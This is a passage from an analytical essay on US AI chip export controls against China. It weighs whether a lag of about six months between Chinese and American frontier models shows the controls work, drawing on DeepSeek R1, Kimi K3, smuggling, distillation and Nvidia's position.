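In symbols, with "effective" meaning that the controls added several months to the lag:

odds after = odds before × P(observed lag if effective) / P(observed lag if not)

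The probabilities in this table are invented. The last column is for an analyst who starts out undecided, at 50%.

| Lag in 2026 | Probability if the controls added several months | Probability if they made little difference | Analyst's belief that they added several months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 months | 15% | 30% | 33% |
| 4 to 8 months | 45% | 40% | 53% |
| Over 8 months | 40% | 30% | 57% |

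A six-month lag multiplies the analyst's odds by 45/40, which raises the belief from 50% to 53%. The change is small because American money and an early start could have produced the same lag.

A supporter who is sure that China would have drawn level without the controls would choose different numbers, and might give a lag of four to eight months only a 10% chance in that world. The same observation would then raise the belief from 50% to 82%. But this result depends on the 10%, which is a claim about what would have happened without the controls. The supporter has to defend that claim with evidence about chips, budgets and talent, because the lag cannot prove it.

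The probabilities in each column must also add up to 100%, so if a long lag would raise confidence in the controls, some shorter lag must lower it. Someone who would have counted any lag as a success can't learn from the actual lag whether the controls work.

Some supporters stated their expectations in advance. In March 2025, Allen wrote that even "extremely aggressive export controls" could not realistically keep the United States more than one or two years ahead (Fortune, 2025). A six-month lag fits that prediction, but so does almost any lag under two years.

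Amodei's essay contains two more specific predictions. He expected American developers' chip advantage over DeepSeek to grow greatly with the next generation of data centers. It probably has, given that OpenAI alone had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. He also expected that several companies would be able to build good reasoning models only for a short time, because later models would need far more compute. That looks wrong so far, since Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all released models in the first seven months of 2026 that trailed the American frontier by less than six months. If the chip advantage grew but the Chinese lag did not, either compute matters less than Amodei assumed or Chinese developers found ways around the shortage.

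RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls can hamper a whole industry more easily than a single training run, because a company with few chips can still train one leading model but can't run it for many users. The effects should then appear in how many customers Chinese companies can serve and what it costs them. This account is reasonable and fits Z.ai's price rises. It also means that supporters of the controls should put little weight on benchmark scores, even those that show a comfortable American lead.

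### A wide gap as success, a narrow gap as a reason to tighten

Supporters have cited very different news in favour of the same policy. In December 2025, McGuire took Huawei's weakness as a sign that the controls were working. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that China was not falling further behind, and that the best response was to cut it off from American computing power. In his 2025 testimony, Chhabra described the controls on chipmaking tools as "working but not well enough", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that the controls have been a great success but "have not gone far enough".

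It is hard to judge whether the controls work, partly because nobody set a target. Since 2022 the American aim has been to keep "as large of a lead as possible", as McGuire wrote for CFR, and no lag is short enough to count as a failure by that standard. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that without agreed measures of success, the controls are "alternately hailed one moment and vilified the next" by analysts.

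Supporters of the controls reply that leaks and distillation explain why the gap is small. Anthropic says Chinese companies get access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centers, and to American models by collecting their answers on a mass scale. According to Chhabra, the United States could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" if Chinese companies had not distilled its models. Compared with his estimate of the actual lead, that means distillation shortened the lead by six to nine months, or half. He gave no calculation for the figure in the reported remarks.

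Some evidence supports this reply. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggling and rental supply about half of the compute. In an IFP projection that Astral Codex Ten cites, smuggling at its usual rate cuts America's advantage in new compute from 31-fold to tenfold. People can also want to close leaks in the export controls while thinking the policy is sound.

But the reply replaces the claim that the controls, as enforced, have kept the lead large with the claim that they would make it larger if the government closed the loopholes. The more chips that leaked through, the more plausible the second claim is, and the less of today's lead anyone can credit to the controls. Distillation raises a further problem, because a chip rule does not directly prevent it. Anthropic answers that a developer still needs a minimum of compute to make use of the answers it collects, and McGuire argues that distillation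 replaces only part of the training process. Both are probably right, but neither point shows how many months the chip rules have added to the lead.

Supporters can answer the charge by saying in advance what would prove them wrong, and Anthropic has come close to doing so. It expects that closing both channels could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If Washington enforced its remote-access rule and American companies mostly stopped distillation, but Chinese models still trailed by only six months in 2028, that would be strong evidence against the argument. A lead of 18 months would be good evidence that chips and distillation together had kept China close, though it would not show how much each had contributed.

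### Why a few months might matter

Most supporters of the controls think AI is not an ordinary technology. If it were, half a year's delay would be a modest return on a policy that costs American chipmakers billions of dollars in sales. Brookings published a critique after Washington announced the H200 sales in December 2025, arguing that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence being near and that progress seemed to have levelled off. The claim about progress now looks wrong, since the best score on Epoch AI's index was still rising by about 14 points a year in September 2026.

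When progress is fast, a short lag means a large difference in ability. scaling01 notes that the length of the software tasks models can handle doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind handles tasks about a third as long as the leader's. A model one year behind handles tasks an eighth as long, and at two years, the upper end of Anthropic's goal, the fraction is 1/64.

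The difference could grow further once AI does much of the research on new AI. Suppose a new American model doubles the speed of research, and a Chinese developer builds its equal six months later. During those six months, the American developer makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace. The lag is still six months, but the distance between the two models has doubled. Amodei thinks a temporary lead might become durable this way, though he says it is unclear whether it would last. Alperovitch goes further and says the first country to reach that point may gain a lead that nobody can ever close.

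Compute would matter even more in such a period. The AI Futures Project modelled a company that uses AI to multiply its research staff a thousandfold, with each AI researcher as good as the best humans. In the model, progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the new researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments. A country short of chips could therefore fall behind even if it had excellent researchers, human or AI.

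If the decisive years for AI are 2027 and 2028, the performance gap created by export controls doesn't have to last long. Short timelines therefore also address a common doubt about the controls, since Del Sozzo and colleagues find little evidence, past or present, that such a gap lasts. AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement is weak, and in the late 2030s if it is strong. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if transformative AI arrives only then. The value of the controls therefore depends on a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, which is unrelated to the current gap between models.

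### The lead as time for safety

Some supporters of the controls want the lead so that American companies have time to be careful. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Some safety measures would use up much more of the American lead than others. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the American safety laws under discussion in 2025 would add 1–2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. By the essay's rule of thumb, that would shorten the lead by less than a week, but a pause of several months to solve a safety problem could use up the whole lead.

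*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that if racing only means a rival gets the same dangerous capabilities a few months later, a country that gives up safety rules to protect its lead has accepted uncontrolled risks for very little. Both arguments can be right, since a few months may be useful for testing without being a good reason to skip it. The lead improves safety only if American companies use the time for testing.

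It is tempting to read the lag as the length of pause that the United States could afford: if China is six months behind, American companies could stop for six months. But today's lag was measured while American companies were moving at full speed, and Chinese developers might move at a different pace if the leaders slowed down. With the lead measured in months of progress at the present American pace, and both countries' speeds as fractions of that pace,

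months until China catches up = lead / (Chinese pace − American pace)

For a lead of six months, the formula gives these results:

| Chinese pace during the slowdown | If American companies go at half speed | If they stop completely |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 months | 8 months |
| Half speed | Never | 12 months |

If American progress stopped, Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because they derive some of their abilities from the United States, as tilmanr and Schaeffer stress. They would have no new American models to distil or methods to copy, and the existing ones would help them less as they caught up.

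A slowdown could also have the opposite effect if the Chinese government sees a rare chance to take the lead and pools the country's chips. In AI Futures Project's scenario, China gathers two-thirds of its compute into one national project, while American compute stays divided among rival companies. The leading American developer then has only one and a half to two times as much compute as the Chinese project, even though the United States has five times as much as China overall.

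The chip controls would matter more during a slowdown than they do now. A developer close behind others can make up for a shortage of chips by copying their work, but one that has to make advances itself needs compute for experiments.

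## The case that a small lead shows the controls fail

Opponents of the controls cite the same lag of about six months that supporters do. They argue that if four years of restrictions have left Chinese developers only half a year behind, the restrictions are not working. This argument became popular in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the $5.6 million figure

R1 is a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained it. Engineers took the basic version of V3, the company's general model, and gave it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming tasks, without showing it how to reason. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A program rewarded solutions that reached the right answer in the required format, and training then made similar solutions more likely.

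On AIME, a mathematics competition, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers, well above the average human competitor. Because this early version sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training to produce R1, whose weights it then published.

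The Washington Times (2025) reported that R1 caught American researchers and security officials off guard. Its timing should not have surprised them. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the company had told senior officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, and R1 arrived four months after o1. R1's apparent cost probably surprised them more.

The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million is for V3, not R1. DeepSeek-AI calculated it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) by multiplying the hours its chips had worked by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

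| Stage of V3's training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The total leaves out earlier research and experiments, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Renting the roughly 50,000 Nvidia chips that DeepSeek reportedly owned for a year would cost $876 million at $2 an hour each, 157 times the published total.

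The figure is believable as the cost of one training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that a model of V3's size should need 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. But the figure leaves out the research that came before the run, which is part of the cost of catching up with the frontier.

Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so R1 is evidence only against the first version of the controls. The H800 passed data to other chips slowly, but DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that let the chips calculate while they exchanged data, which hid most of the delay.

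Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% on 27 January 2025, according to a CNBC report cited in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). If a good model needed only 2,000 chips, investors had reason to fear lower sales, and officials had reason to doubt that export controls could keep so few chips out of China. But The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* points out that demand for computing power then rose, partly because reasoning models like R1 use much more computation per answer.

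### Kimi K3 and the reaction in Washington

In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said America's commanding lead was gone. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) cited analysts who thought the model showed the limits of the chip controls.

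People describe the gap very differently. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports the shortest estimate, from Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) gives the view of David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) includes comments to the Associated Press by Samm Sacks, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University.

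| Speaker | Date | Description of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, White House adviser | 17 July 2026 | Kimi K3 is "at or near the frontier" on some benchmarks |
| Ryan Fedasiuk, American Enterprise Institute | 18 July 2026 | "A matter of weeks", down from six to eight months |
| Dean Ball, OpenAI | July 2026 | In coding, Kimi K3 matches the best public models of January to March |
| Samm Sacks, Johns Hopkins | September 2026 | "Narrow and fragile" |

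Ball's description implies a lag of 3.5 to 6.5 months, consistent with Kimi K3's five-month lag on Epoch AI's index. A lag of "weeks" fits only the Artificial Analysis ranking, where the two models ahead of Kimi K3 were weeks old. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on that ranking, behind newer American models.

Officials and advisers drew several different conclusions from Kimi K3, and dropping the chip controls was not prominent among them. David Sacks blamed both American restrictions on new data centers and the push for government approval of models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. His proposals included a "pro-export" policy, but that phrase also covers sales to allies, so it does not commit him to selling more chips to China.

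Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed rule-breaking. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used such chips in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Acquiring the servers is the more serious charge, because renting such chips abroad was probably still legal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the accusation (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

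Chow listed three questions facing Washington after the release: how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026), the White House and Congress considered proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models. Huang warned officials against banning the Chinese ones, according to Hess's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns US officials about banning Chinese open-weight models* (2026). Ball expected milder measures, such as official warnings about possible backdoors that would discourage banks and other regulated companies from using Chinese models.

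Washington tightened the chip rules in November, even though many people had taken a model as proof that the controls had failed.

### Near-parity despite the controls

The simplest argument is that the controls were supposed to hold China back and China has nearly caught up. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued after Kimi K3's release that the controls rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), discussing DeepSeek's V3, argues more modestly that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from building models near the frontier. That is clearly true but a weak objection, since even supporters of the controls such as Gregory Allen expected a lead of no more than one or two years.

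One reply is that catching up takes fewer resources than advancing the frontier, so Chinese developers can stay close with much less compute but might not be able to take the lead. If that is right, a small, steady gap doesn't show whether the controls work. We would expect one if the controls kept China in second place, but also if they did nothing and American companies led because they had more money.

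Another reply is that chip rules take years to work. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-center chips in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. If a rule caps the speed of the chips China may buy, and the cap starts at the level of the best chip on sale, then

speed of the best chip / speed of the capped chip = 2^(years / 1.43)

The ratio is 1.6 after one year, 2.6 after two and 7 after four. A fixed cap therefore has little effect on the first models trained under it and a much larger effect on later ones.

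This reply was strong in January 2025, when DeepSeek's best models still came from chips bought under the first rule. It is weaker now that more than four years have passed, and anyone who still asks for patience should say when the effect will appear. But the cap was neither fixed nor fully enforced. Washington allowed licences for much faster chips in January 2026, and Moonshot allegedly used some of Nvidia's best chips in Thailand. Kimi K3 may therefore show how well a Chinese developer can do with access to restricted chips.

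Supporters also object that one good model is not parity in AI as a whole, which includes serving millions of users and running experiments. Somaia partly concedes this, writing that a small developer can build a frontier model "even if it can't afford to serve one". Chen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that, within two weeks of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot was looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to build a much larger successor.

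By July 2026, at least five Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Meituan, were within several months of the frontier. Fortune (2026) reported that month that LongCat-2.0, from Meituan, a food-delivery company, matched models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February. Opponents are right that the controls have not kept Chinese developers from building strong models, but there is much less evidence that China is close to the United States in the capacity to run them.

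### Scarcity, efficiency and open release

Some critics go further and argue that the controls helped Chinese developers by forcing them to get more out of fewer chips. Somaia cites Mooncake, software that Moonshot built because it did not have enough chips. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, agreed that good research had made up for a lot of Moonshot's shortage of compute.

V3 is the most popular example. DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, while Meta used 30.8 million on the better H100s for Llama 3.1-405B, which was no stronger. Most of this 11-fold difference comes from one design choice. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each word, about 11 times as many as V3, a "mixture of experts" that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. Scarcity did not produce the main idea, since Google researchers had built large models of this kind years earlier without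 any shortage of chips. DeepSeek did refine the design and make it work with slower connections between chips.

Jin and colleagues offer broader evidence. They counted "forks", copies that programmers make of a project to work on it, for software related to language models. Around major American policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 rule, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute.

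The difference in forks is large as a ratio but amounts to about one extra copy per project every seven or eight weeks. Popular models released around the same dates could also have caused some of the rise, so the researchers report an association and do not claim that the controls caused the rise. The shift in research topics is better evidence that developers responded to scarcity, but it does not show that they made faster progress than they would have with more chips. A company with plenty of chips can use the same efficient methods, and DeepSeek published many of its own.

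Openness has several causes too. Ball attributes about a quarter of the Chinese government's tolerance of open release to factors other than its view of AI risks, mainly a lack of chips for serving customers. A company that lacks the chips to serve everyone loses less by giving its model's weights away. Ball works for OpenAI, which competes with these free models. Jin and colleagues trace Chinese policies favouring open innovation to 2015, seven years before the first broad chip rule, so the controls probably strengthened an existing trend.

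If the controls did encourage Chinese developers to release their models openly, they had a drawback that no measure of the lag reflects. American companies now compete around the world against capable models that anyone can download and Washington cannot withdraw.

### Sales lost to Huawei

Huang's main argument is about chipmakers rather than models. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he said the United States is best served when the world builds its AI "on American technology". Two days earlier, he had told House members that shutting out American suppliers could help Huawei gain scale and spread Chinese influence, *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports. A year before, he had argued that selling China slower chips would push buyers away without hindering Beijing, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia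 chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*.

Nvidia would earn billions of dollars from the sales Huang recommends. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His financial interest is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't justify dismissing it.

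A shortage of fast memory now limits Huawei's output more than a lack of customers does, so more Chinese orders cannot raise output much this year. Those orders can pay for new factories and encourage programmers to write software for Huawei's chips, so Huang's argument is stronger for the 2030s than for 2026. Even then, he would have to show that Beijing would let Nvidia keep the market. Chinese leaders have wanted technological self-reliance for years and could favour Huawei whatever Washington allows Nvidia to sell.

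There is little sign so far that lost sales have weakened Nvidia. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* described the company's first-quarter earnings in 2026 as record-breaking, and Nvidia's forecast included no revenue from China. Sales to China would have added to its revenue, but American demand has kept it growing without them.

### Leaks

Opponents also argue that if Chinese developers get the chips anyway, by smuggling them or renting them abroad, the controls impose costs on American companies for little benefit. Patel said in July that renting chips abroad was so easy that it made part of the restrictions pointless.

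By December, it was hard to deny that restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China. SemiAnalysis estimated that enough had ended up there to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this difference arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them. But many of the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers and far too much for ordinary ones.

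Senators from both parties concluded that the government should stop the leaks. "That door must be locked," said Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the committee. Whether the leaks justify enforcing the controls or repealing them depends on whether enforcement can work at a reasonable cost. Some early evidence comes from the weeks after the November rule. Moonshot dropped its deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data centers that had signed Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips.

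These reactions show that a rule can change behaviour quickly, but not that it will keep doing so. Nvidia has developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips, but Huang told the senators that some customers and countries might not accept it, and that identifying the final users of rented chips "is a real problem" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. If Chinese developers still have as many foreign chips in 2028 as they do today, after serious enforcement, the case for repeal will be much stronger.

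### What the controls were meant to achieve

Whether the controls fail depends on their goals. American officials have given several, and a small gap between models is relevant to only some of them.

| Stated aim | Source | What a gap of about six months shows |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced computing from China's military, weapons designers and surveillance agencies | Commerce Department, 2022 | Little, because it does not show who uses the chips |
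| Keep as large a lead as possible | American officials since 2022 | Failure only if the lead would have been just as large without the controls |
| Strengthen the American technology ecosystem | Commerce Department, January 2026 | Little, because the test is whose chips and models other countries use |
| Send the most advanced chips to American companies, "not Chinese shell companies" | White House, December 2026 | Nothing, because the test is where the chips go |

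The military aim of 2022 is the most specific, and whether it was met depends on what Chinese models can do rather than how far they trail. Kimi K3, which the Chinese army can download, is far stronger than GPT-4, the best public model in 2023. If officials hoped to keep AI of GPT-4's standard from the Chinese military, they failed, and a longer lag would only have delayed this. But weapons designers also use chips directly, for work such as simulating explosions and aircraft, and language-model benchmarks don't measure how much of that work the controls have prevented.

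The aims also conflict, because selling older chips to China may both strengthen the American technology ecosystem and shorten the American lead. A supporter of the controls can therefore call the January 2026 rule a retreat while Huang calls it a success, even though they agree on its effects.

### Whether opponents argue both ways

Huang has made several statements about China and its chips that are hard to reconcile.

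| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| Before December 2026 | Nobody is smuggling or diverting Nvidia's chips to China |
| December 2025 | "We support export control", and American companies should have "the best and the most and first" |
| 2026 | China has "all the chips they need" |
| 3 December 2026 | "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" |
| 3 December 2026 | American companies should be free to compete with older chips, if the government permits it |

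Huang has changed his mind about smuggling, or at least his public position. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) reports his earlier denial, and Fortune (2025) reports his remarks of December 2025. Changing position is reasonable when the facts change, but the denial was convenient for Nvidia, which wanted to keep selling in Southeast Asia.

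The deeper problem with this case is how much chips matter. If China has all the chips it needs, selling it more American chips would do no harm, but China would also have little reason to buy them. Moonshot's search for Blackwells and Z.ai's price rises suggest that Chinese developers are short of chips. And if chips matter so little that selling them is harmless, it is unclear why the United States should insist on having the most and the best.

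The two claims can be consistent if American chips would replace Huawei's, leaving China's total computing power unchanged. But the January 2026 rule could allow sales of about 890,000 H200s, each with roughly the arithmetic power of an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei's whole output in 2026 to equal 880,000 H100s. For the sales to add nothing, every chip Huawei made that year would have to go unsold. Chinese companies short of compute would almost certainly buy both.

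An opponent of the controls could defend Huang's view more easily by admitting that the sales would help Chinese developers somewhat. Large sales of H200s would have shortened the lag by one to two months, by the rough estimate in the previous section. The opponent could accept the shorter lag in exchange for more revenue and influence, especially if American companies still got the newest chips first. This argument doesn't depend on the lag being small.

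Opponents of the controls who rely on the small gap should accept the same test they apply to supporters. If a six-month lag in 2026 shows that the controls fail, a twelve-month lag after the remote-access rule takes hold would have to count in the controls' favour.
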